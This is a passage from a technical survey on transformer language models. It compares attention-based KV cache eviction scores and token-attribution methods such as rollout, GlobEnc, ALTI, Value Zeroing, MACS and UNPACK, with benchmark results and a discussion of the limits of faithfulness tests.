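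This score doesn't need the fixed-identity assumption. The sum runs over reading positions but not over layers, so every weight in it falls on the same stored vector. Dropping the entry removes that vector, along with whatever mixture of tokens it holds. In "the key to the cabinets", position 5 might hold more information about "key" than about "cabinets" by layer 20. If later positions keep attending to it at that layer, its entry for that layer should stay in the cache, whichever word the information came from. The same position can also be worth keeping in one head and not in another, which would make little sense if the score measured the importance of a word.

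A short calculation shows why low attention is a good reason to drop an entry. Suppose the dropped entries would have received a share $w$ of a head's attention. Let $f_{\text{kept}}$ and $f_{\text{dropped}}$ be the weighted averages of the value vectors in the two groups. The full output is

$$f=(1-w)\,f_{\text{kept}}+w\,f_{\text{dropped}}.$$

After eviction, as *MomentKV* (2026) explains, the softmax spreads all the attention over the remaining entries, and the output becomes $f_{\text{kept}}$. The error is then

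$$f_{\text{kept}}-f=w\,(f_{\text{kept}}-f_{\text{dropped}}).$$

If the dropped entries would have received 5% of the attention, the error is 5% of the difference between the attention-weighted averages of the kept and dropped value vectors. The premise that weights measure the size of contributions still matters, because this difference depends on the value vectors themselves.

Eviction also relies on past attention to predict future attention. A token that has received little attention so far may become essential when the user asks about it, and by then the model can't recover it. The remaining entries also share the attention that the evicted ones would have received, which raises their scores and makes it harder for newer entries to replace them.

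Some methods mix positions on purpose. *SELKV* (Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues, 2026) merges the value vectors of dropped entries into similar ones that remain. A merged entry would normally receive about as much attention as a single position, so the method raises its attention score to account for the entries merged into it. The cache still works even though a merged entry no longer represents one position, let alone one word.

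### Where the assumption returns

Using one ranking to decide which positions to keep in every layer brings back a weaker form of the fixed-identity assumption. Suppose a program adds up each position's attention over all layers and keeps the same 1,000 positions in each. For this to work, a position that is useful in one layer has to be useful in the others, even though each layer stores a different vector there. The assumption is weaker because the positions don't have to represent their own tokens.

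A global ranking can avoid this by treating each entry separately. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, rank every combination of layer, head and position in one list. The cache can then keep the entry for position 5 in layer 14 and drop the one in layer 3. Their raw scores aren't comparable between layers, so they divide each score by the total for its layer. With this ranking, Llama-3.1-8B kept far more entries in layers 13 and 14 than in layers 3 and 24, and the number kept for a single head varied by up to 500 between inputs. Keeping the same positions in every layer would suit such a model badly.

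Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, bring the assumption back in another way. They adapt PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. If position 50 attends to position 20, and position 20 attends to position 5, then position 5 gets some credit from position 50. Their method, PRKV, starts with scores $u$ that favour recent positions and repeatedly passes credit along the attention weights $Q$:

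$$r\leftarrow \alpha\,rQ+(1-\alpha)\,u.$$

All the weights come from the same layer. But when position 50 attends to position 20 in that layer, it receives a value vector that the model computed before position 20 received anything from position 5 in the same layer. The new information can reach position 50 through position 20 only in a later layer, which has its own attention weights. Reusing one layer's weights at every step therefore ignores how position 20 changes after it attends to position 5. The credit may still be useful for prediction. Kim and Park found that in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted later attention better than direct attention did.

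Researchers can also make this assumption when they interpret which entries a cache has lost. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (2026) counts how many of a model's 32 layers keep each prompt token, and treats a token that no layer keeps as lost information. Some of that information may survive, because later positions could have copied it before the eviction. The count is a good measure of lost information only if most of a token's information stays at its own position.

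### Accumulated attention compared with other scores

For most long-text tasks, attention from recent positions is a better guide to which entries to keep than attention accumulated over the whole text. Gu and colleagues compared eviction methods on LongBench, whose tasks include question answering, summarising and code completion. Each model could keep 1,000 entries, except LLaMA-2, which could keep 720. SnapKV uses only the last few reading positions, typically 32, and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. AhaKV also uses recent positions, but sharpens the softmax for long texts and multiplies each score by the squared length of the value vector.

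| Average LongBench score | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 41.94 | 42.47 | 27.28 | 33.25 |
| First few and most recent positions only | 33.55 | 32.46 | 23.27 | 27.18 |
| Accumulated attention (H2O) | 38.93 | 36.24 | 24.51 | 31.09 |
| Recent window (SnapKV) | 40.99 | 41.30 | 26.39 | 32.39 |
| AhaKV | 41.63 | 41.84 | 26.78 | 33.08 |

H2O did worst on the task of finding one passage among many. Qwen2 scored 22.7 on that task with H2O and 38.5 with SnapKV, close to the 39.3 it reached with a full cache. But H2O beat SnapKV on summaries in all four models, perhaps because a summary has to draw on more than the passages the last few tokens attend to.

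Scoring tokens by the attention they receive from a recent window also introduces a bias. *EMS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that position encodings strengthen attention between nearby tokens, so SnapKV tends to keep the end of a prompt, whereas H2O keeps the beginning. In a multiple-choice example from the coverage study, SnapKV gave little weight to the correct answer, which was the first option, and kept mostly the last few tokens in every layer. *EMS* scales the two methods' scores to the same average and uses the higher one for each token. With 256 cache entries, the full method raised the LongBench average by more than 1.28 points across four models, but it also merges entries, so the new score may explain only part of the gain.

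Selecting entries by high average attention also tends to pick near-duplicates. According to *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026), a small cache can fill up with entries from one prominent part of a text while the model loses evidence from elsewhere. The paper therefore adds terms for how much an entry's attention varies and how closely it resembles entries already chosen.

The evidence on value vectors is mixed. In Gu and colleagues' own test on five datasets, leaving out their lengths lowered AhaKV's average from 50.6 to 49.1, about as much as going back to attention from all positions. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, found almost no benefit when they multiplied the H2O score by the length of the value vector. They removed 60% of the cache and measured how often the models answered questions exactly right:

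| Exact answers | HotpotQA, Gemma-7B | HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Qasper, Gemma-7B | Qasper, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 55% | 72% | 50% | 65% |
| Accumulated attention | 12% | 47% | 6% | 54% |
| Accumulated attention × value length | 13% | 46% | 6% | 58% |
| Accumulated attention, larger budgets for sensitive layers | 18% | 67% | 38% | 60% |

The Qasper test had only 100 questions, so the gain from 54% to 58% is four answers. Dividing the same memory unevenly between layers usually helped far more. When Dehghanighobadi and Fischer pruned one layer at a time, most of the damage came from a few layers, which differed between models and datasets. They set the budgets in the last row by measuring how well each layer's hidden states withstood the removal of 10% of the words.

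*SELKV* makes another comparison, using attention from a recent window. Bouyahiaoui and colleagues kept the 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's cache entries that ranked highest by attention times value length and dropped the rest. The model then averaged 39.7 on LongBench, compared with 39.8 with SnapKV and 40.5 with the full cache. The two selection methods also combine heads differently, but value lengths clearly brought no large gain.

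Mai and Kim report larger improvements from combining value vectors with a global ranking. Their method, LaProx, multiplies an entry's recent attention by the length of its value vector after the head's output matrix. They compared it with SnapKV and two refinements of it on 16 LongBench datasets, with an average of only 128 entries per head:

| Average LongBench score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
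|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 49.5 | 48.0 | 46.2 |
| SnapKV | 42.3 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| AdaKV (shares memory unevenly between heads) | 43.1 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| CriticalKV (also uses projected value vectors) | 42.9 | 41.1 | 39.2 |
| LaProx | 45.2 | 44.0 | 41.6 |

CriticalKV shows that using projected value vectors doesn't guarantee a large gain on its own, and AdaKV shows the same for moving memory between heads. Mai and Kim also found that a shared ranking could make results worse when the score was less suitable. Combining projected value vectors with moving memory between heads seems to matter more than either alone.

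PRKV's results depend more on the model. With half the cache removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.5 on LongBench with PRKV, compared with 43.7 for SnapKV and 45.4 for the full cache. Expected Attention, which estimates how much attention an entry will receive from future positions, scored 47.1 without following chains of attention, so most of PRKV's lead over SnapKV doesn't require them. With 90% removed from Gemma-3-12B, PRKV scored 35.8, below SnapKV's 37.3. A second version of PRKV, which links positions that receive attention from the same positions, scored 37.6.

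### When random eviction works as well

In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of score matters when a model writes a long chain of reasoning from a short question. They kept every cache entry from the prompt and evicted others at random, separately in each head. Across three models and five tasks, random eviction was significantly better than an established method in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one. They tested SnapKV but not H2O.

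To find out why, they gave other methods the same protection for the prompt. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems (MATH500, with 1,024 entries per head) and difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond, with 2,048):

| How the method chooses entries | MATH500, prompt unprotected | MATH500, prompt kept | GPQA, prompt unprotected | GPQA, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-window attention (SnapKV) | 70.3% | 82.9% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
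| Most recent entries | 24.6% | 84.3% | 9.3% | 51.9% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% | 23.1% | 53.0% |

The full cache scored 93.9% and 56.2%. SnapKV had a large advantage when the prompt was not protected from eviction, apparently because its scoring kept more of the question, but it did worse than random eviction once every method kept the prompt. In Phi-4-reasoning, a larger model, SnapKV with the prompt protected came within about two points of random eviction.

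Wang, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A model restates the intermediate results it still needs, and every head stores its own entry for each position. When they tested this by planting a fact in the text, the model almost never retrieved the fact if only one head had kept it, but almost always did if several had.

The result doesn't carry over directly to LongBench, where nearly all the text is prompt and keeping it whole would save no memory. Even in the reasoning tests, random eviction was weakest on programming problems, whose long prompts used up much of the budget. Qwen3-32B scored 80.6% on these problems with random eviction and 83.4% with TriAttention, which also keeps the prompt but predicts future attention from the keys. A good importance score should matter most for a fact that appears only once in the text.

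A cache can work well even if the score it uses to evict entries doesn't identify important tokens. Random scores preserved the models' answers about as well as scores based on attention. Good results after eviction are therefore weak evidence that the entries with the most attention were the important ones, unless random eviction with the same prompt protected does clearly worse.

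## Methods that correct the layer-by-layer product

Attention rollout traces information back through the layers by multiplying one matrix per layer, but it fills each matrix with averaged attention weights and assumes that the residual connection supplies half of every new state. In 2022 and 2023, several methods kept the multiplication but replaced those numbers with measured contributions. Of the more recent methods, one also traces credit through the feed-forward networks, while others stop tracing in some or all layers.

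### Vector lengths instead of weights

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaces each attention weight with the length of the vector that one position contributes to another. It builds on the split that Kobayashi and colleagues used for their mixing ratio, which counts the residual connection as part of a position's contribution to itself. It also includes BERT's second layer normalisation, which follows the feed-forward network, but leaves out that network's output because it is non-linear and cannot be split exactly by position.

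Let $x^{l}_{i\leftarrow j}$ be the part of the new state at position $i$ that comes from position $j$ in layer $l$. GlobEnc then computes

$$N^l_{ij}=\lVert x^{l}_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert,\qquad R^l=N^l R^{l-1}.$$

It needs no added identity matrix, because the diagonal of $N^l$ already includes the residual connection.

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks. They compared each token's score for CLS with the length of the product of its gradient and input vector. The table gives the rank correlations for different ways of filling the matrices, which are multiplied across layers in the same way each time.

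| What fills the matrices | Film reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share of one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual share of one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
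| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Using lengths and measuring the residual connection each help, and they help most together. The collapse in the fifth row is surprising because including the first normalisation describes the layer more completely. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few entries in each normalisation have extreme learned weights, and that these weights have opposite effects in the two normalisations. Including only one normalisation therefore leaves a distortion that the other would partly cancel.

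They also tested vector lengths without the product. On film reviews, the lengths in layer 12 alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the gradient scores, and no other single layer did better. Multiplying through all the layers raised this to 0.77. A single layer's lengths correct the size of each contribution but still credit it to the token at that position, so the gap suggests that the fixed-identity assumption introduces substantial error even when the sizes are right. Some of the gain may instead come from using 12 layers rather than one, which they could have checked by testing a sum of the layers but didn't.

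GlobEnc drops the assumption that an attention weight measures how much one position contributes to another. It also puts heads on a common scale by adding their vectors before measuring the result. Like rollout, it still assumes that shares multiply from layer to layer, and it can't give a token a negative score.

### Distance from the output

Length alone overstates vectors that cancel one another. Ferrando and colleagues developed ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) at about the same time as GlobEnc, and their measure also depends on direction. It uses the state $y_i$ after attention, the residual connection and the first normalisation. Apart from a constant, this state is the sum of one vector $t_{ij}$ for each position $j$. ALTI scores each vector by how close it comes to the whole sum:

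$$d_{ij}=\lVert y_i-t_{ij}\rVert_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ik})}.$$

The subscript 1 means that the length of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose this over the usual length because a few entries in BERT's hidden states are very large, and squaring them would let them dominate. A vector equal to $y_i$ gets the highest score. A vector that is no closer to $y_i$ than the zero vector gets nothing. The shares in each row add up to 1, and their product over the layers gives the attribution:

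$$R^L=C^L C^{L-1}\cdots C^1 .$$

An earlier example had a head that reads from three tokens. Their weighted vectors were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 1), so the output was (0.5, 1). If these vectors made up the whole state, the different measures would give:

| Token | Share of total vector length | Contribution weight | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

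ALTI assigns A a contribution of zero because A's vector overshoots the output. The output's first entry is 0.5, and A's entry of 1 is as far from that as zero is. Yet the output would be quite different without A, at (−0.5, 1). The cut-off at zero helps to produce sharp maps, but it can discard tokens that matter.

ALTI also deals with the problem that summed attention gives every layer the same total. A layer whose attention adds little to the residual connection has a matrix close to the identity, so it hardly changes the product over layers. But the matrices leave out the feed-forward networks, and the method leaves out the classifier on top of the model. Like rollout, it produces the same map whichever class is being explained.

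Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on classifying sentiment and on predicting whether a masked verb is singular or plural. The table gives BERT's scores for comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method | SST-2: comp. | SST-2: suff. | IMDB: comp. | IMDB: suff. | Verb number: comp. | Verb number: suff. |
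|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Gradient length | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.192 | 0.052 | 0.284 | 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

ALTI has the best score in every column, and rollout has the worst. On a fourth dataset, Yelp reviews, the paper lists two different comprehensiveness scores for ALTI, 0.255 and 0.221, but both are far above the 0.111 for integrated gradients.

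Most of the improvement comes from taking the vectors' direction into account. On SST-2, a product of vector lengths with only the first normalisation had a comprehensiveness of 0.134. Replacing the lengths with distances raised it to 0.300, and measuring distance by absolute values instead of squares added only 0.017. This agrees with the evidence from Llama that direction matters more than relative length. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, although GlobEnc depends on it.

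Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting values. ALTI's rankings agreed better across the versions than those of gradient methods. The researchers count this in ALTI's favour, but ALTI ignores the classifier, which removes one source of variation. Stability alone is also weak evidence, since rollout's nearly flat maps for images were stable too.

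### Removing one value vector at a time

Neither GlobEnc nor ALTI can divide the output of a feed-forward network among positions. Value Zeroing, the method of *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), avoids the need to divide it. It sets the value vectors at position $j$ to zero in every head of one layer and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

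$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(h_i^{\neg j},\,h_i\right).$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Deleting the token would change them, so the result would reflect a different pattern of attention. The comparison comes after the feed-forward network and both normalisations, so it includes their effect on what position $j$ supplied.

Value Zeroing goes further than GlobEnc or ALTI in replacing weights with measured effects, but it can give low scores to two positions that supply the same information, because removing either one may change little. The method also leaves the residual connection in place, so the scores don't measure how much of its old state each position keeps, which a product over layers needs. The Value Zeroing paper defends this choice by arguing that the old state is already a mixture of tokens, so counting all of it as the position's own content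 understates mixing.

The paper tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and the cue is "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share of the masked position's score than the other layer-by-layer methods for measuring mixing did. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

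Value Zeroing also agreed better with a separate test, in which a classifier predicted from the masked position's hidden state whether the cue was singular or plural. Across layers, the correlation between the classifier's success and the share of the score on the cue was 0.65 for Value Zeroing and −0.96 for gradient × input. These figures are rough because they are based on only 12 layers and the input. Looking for the cue layer by layer can also penalise a correct score, because it relies on the fixed-identity assumption. By layer 9, information about "pictures" may have moved to another position, such as that of "Martha", and a correct score for layer 9 would then highlight that position instead.

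For the whole model, the paper multiplied the matrices as rollout does and compared the result with the effect of blanking out each token. The correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI. These correlations are low, perhaps partly because most words in these sentences hardly affect the answer, so their ranking is mostly noise.

### Attention that stays on one position

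The next method works on language models that generate text, and it doesn't trace anything. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, look for prompt tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. For each generated token, their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) takes the largest weight on position $j$ among the heads of each layer and multiplies the results:

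$$C_j=\prod_{l}\left(0.8\,\max_h \alpha_j^{l,h}+0.2\right).$$

The 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling to nearly zero when a single layer gives it almost no attention. The method also spreads any attention to previously generated tokens evenly over the prompt, but leaving out that step changed almost nothing.

Unlike in rollout's product, each factor here is a weight on position $j$, and no credit moves between positions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over layers, so MACS is a form of summed attention that gives higher scores to tokens that receive consistent attention across layers. A token with maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in two layers scores 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.26, although both pairs of weights add up to 1.

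MACS therefore keeps the fixed-identity assumption and the premise that a weight measures a contribution. It changes only how weights from different heads and layers combine. Lan and colleagues attribute rollout's diffuse maps partly to hidden states becoming more alike with depth. If they do, weights in the upper layers are also less informative about individual tokens, and MACS relies on those weights as much as on any others.

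The method nevertheless works well for finding answers. Lan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 350 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. To measure faithfulness, they blocked either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens and compared how much of the original output remained. AttnLRP passes a relevance score backwards through the model, using a fixed rule for each type of operation. AtMan weakens attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

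| Method | Finding the answer (1 is perfect) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

The scores for MACS and AttnLRP are too close to tell apart, given margins of error of about 0.03 and 0.02 in the two columns, but MACS slowed generation by 23%, compared with 53% for AttnLRP. Rollout is a weak baseline here because the causal mask pushes its credit towards the first token, and this can happen in each of Llama's 32 layers.

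For the first column, Lan and colleagues kept each method's score from whichever generation step ranked the answer highest. For MACS, in 98% of cases, that step came before the model began to write the answer. This is consistent with the model looking up the answer before writing it. Averaging over heads instead of taking the maximum still scored 0.570, so even a fairly simple combination of untraced attention weights can locate an answer that the model only has to look up.

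That success doesn't show that each position still represents its own token. An answer usually spans several neighbouring tokens, and much of the mixing probably happens among them. The faithfulness test doesn't show this either, because Lan and colleagues remove a token by blocking attention to its position, which also blocks any information the position has gathered from other tokens.

### Passing credit back through queries, keys and values

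UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), works backwards from the output. It divides the score that a language model gives to a particular next token among the heads, feed-forward networks and input vectors that added to the final hidden state. It then passes each component's credit $I$ further back through the model.

In a head, the credit first goes to the positions it read from. With $u_j$ as the value vector after the output matrix, position $j$ receives

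$$I_j=I\,\frac{\alpha_j\,(u_j\cdot d)}{\sum_k\alpha_k\,(u_k\cdot d)} .$$

In the first step, $d$ is the direction that raises the score of the predicted token. In later steps it is the layer's attention output, so this is the same kind of projection as a contribution weight. The method then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value vectors, and passes each share to the earlier components that produced that vector.

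Suppose a head has a credit of 0.6, half of which belongs to position 2. Of that 0.3, UNPACK passes 0.1 to the components that built the value vector at position 2, 0.1 to those that built the key there, and 0.1 to those that built the query at the reading position. A feed-forward network's credit goes to its neurons and then to the components that activated them. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input vectors.

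UNPACK fixes more of the flaws in the argument for summing attention than the earlier methods do. It assigns credit to input tokens through the components that carried their information, so it doesn't have to assume that each position still represents its own token. How it divides credit depends on the length and direction of the value vectors, and credit is comparable across heads and layers because it all comes from the same output score. UNPACK also tracks each head separately, includes the feed-forward networks, and can give a token negative credit.

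It still treats the attention weights as fixed when it divides the credit. A position with zero weight gets no credit from a head, even if its content helped determine where the head attended. In the example of the head that attends to one of two tens digits, the unattended digit would still get no credit from that head. The equal split between query, key and value is also a convention.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the denominator above a minimum, although this loses some credit. Without that limit, the method did no better than chance on a small test of 15 prompts, but the exact minimum made little difference.

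The main faithfulness test used the smallest GPT-2 on 300 sentences. It set input vectors to zero one after another, once starting with the highest-ranked token and once with the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two curves for the predicted token's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085. Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method that uses the same measure of closeness as ALTI, scored 0.084. AttnLRP scored 0.066, a variant of AttnLRP scored 0.049, and a random ranking scored −0.001.

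They also tested splitting a head's credit by attention weights alone. On 50 short prompts about people's names, this ranked the first token highest in 32% of cases. With the projection, the first token never ranked highest, although the method had no rule for ignoring attention sinks.

### Leaving out the early layers

Some researchers have found that, for image models, tracing all the way back to the input makes the maps worse. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested the methods developed for text on three vision transformers. ALTI did well on one, but on another its product was almost entirely zero and it did worse than a random ranking. GlobEnc's scores also shrank towards zero, but on a different model.

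Mehri and colleagues attribute this to multiplying many small numbers. That can't be the whole explanation for ALTI as originally defined, because its rows add up to 1, and so do the rows of a product of such matrices. One possibility is the cut-off at zero, which could empty a row completely. If two contributions of 1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, both are farther from the sum than zero is, so neither gets any credit. The other possibility is that the implementation left out the step that makes the rows add up to 1.

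DecompX, a 2023 successor to GlobEnc and ALTI, avoids separate layer matrices and carries the contributions through to the score of a chosen class. Its maps were still noisy when it started from the first layers. Mehri and colleagues got better results by starting from a later layer, but the best one was hard to choose. Their solution, SkipPLUS, runs a method from every starting layer in the upper half of the model and adds up the maps:

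$$\text{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{l=m}^{L-1}A\left(f_l,\,h^l\right),\qquad m=\lceil L/2\rceil .$$

Here $A$ is the attribution method, $h^l$ holds the hidden states at the chosen starting layer, and $f_l$ is the part of the model that processes them from there. On ordinary photographs and bone X-rays, DecompX with SkipPLUS beat the other methods on nearly every measure. The exception was one model's result on a test that adds patches instead of removing them, where DecompX with SkipPLUS was close to the best.

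The gain has a drawback that the test scores don't measure. A map that starts at layer 12 of a 24-layer model gives credit to the positions at that layer, but SkipPLUS displays it over the original patches. This brings back the fixed-identity assumption for the lower half of the model, while keeping any corrections the underlying method makes in the upper half.

In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same trade-off with ordinary rollout. They want a small device to send only the important parts of an image to a larger model on a server. In their 12-layer model, attention was noisy in the early layers, settled on the main object in the middle layers and drifted towards the background near the end. They therefore multiply only the matrices of layers 7 to 12.

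Im and colleagues reject last-layer attention because a late token "no longer represents only its own patch". Their map has a milder form of this problem, since it stops at positions that have already been through six layers of mixing. It also keeps rollout's raw attention weights and equal split between attention and the residual connection.

When Im and colleagues sent as many patches as they normally would, the server's model classified images more accurately with this selection than with selections based on full rollout or last-layer attention. The selection did about as well as one that used gradients, or slightly better. They chose the range of layers using the same kind of accuracy test, which somewhat favours their method. They repeated the comparison with two larger models on the device, and for one of them the best range began at layer 5.

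It isn't clear that the early layers themselves cause the problem. Tracing through each additional layer also adds error, so skipping layers may help by avoiding that error. The finding also doesn't carry over directly to text. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb-number model, raw attention in the first layer indicated token importance about as well as six layers of rollout.

### The limits of faithfulness tests

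All these comparisons depend on how the test removes information. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests favour methods that work by changing the input, because the tests and the methods both respond to the same unusual inputs. Their own comparison includes no such methods, so ALTI's lead is only over gradients and attention. Chen and colleagues had to select their sentences carefully because, without selection, two thirds of the predicted tokens were line breaks and punctuation, which became *more* likely as the rest of the text was deleted.

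Scores also depend on whether the test adds patches in order of importance or removes them. When Mehri and colleagues added patches to an empty image, even a random order scored well, because vision transformers can recognise an object from scattered pieces. Random orders scored badly when they removed patches instead. To avoid feeding the model blank patches, they left the missing ones out of the input, which is easier with images than with text.

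Gradients are no more reliable as a standard. GlobEnc's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with gradient × input on film reviews, but GlobEnc did worse than gradient × input in the deletion test of Ferrando and colleagues (0.174 against 0.199). GlobEnc's correlation with blank-out on the agreement sentences was about zero. Adding the second normalisation raised the correlation with gradients from −0.21 to 0.77, but the corresponding change in the deletion test was only from 0.134 to 0.174. The models and tasks weren't identical, but a method's rank clearly depends on the standard. If gradient × input were the right answer, one could compute it directly, without GlobEnc.

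Im and colleagues' test has a different limitation because it takes attention weights from the model on the device but measures whether the chosen patches are useful to the server's model. Full rollout marked the main object more clearly than last-layer attention did, but it led to lower accuracy unless the device sent very few patches. A map that outlines the right object can therefore still be a poor way to choose patches for a classifier.

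Even a good faithfulness test on the right model may not distinguish between mechanisms. UNPACK and Information Flow Routes had almost the same faithfulness score, but Information Flow Routes gives the same ranking whichever next word is being explained. Chen and colleagues showed the difference with prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". When no name in the prompt repeated, UNPACK gave the last name 23.9% of the positive credit for predicting that same name and 8.7% for predicting a different one. Information Flow Routes gave it 7.2% in both cases, so it doesn't show that the model tends to copy names.

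UNPACK's account of the mechanism needs outside evidence too. For the name prompts, researchers had already found the heads responsible for the answer by changing parts of GPT-2. UNPACK ranked the main connections between these heads near the top, with median ranks between 1 and 3 when Chen and colleagues left out first-layer heads and between 1 and 7 when they included them. But first-layer heads received a lot of credit whether or not a name was repeated, while the responsible heads in later layers lost much of theirs without the repetition. Chen and colleagues needed matched prompts without the repetition to tell the two groups apart. In a second task, where the model has to complete a later year, they had no suitable matched prompt and couldn't tell from the credit alone which components the answer depended on.
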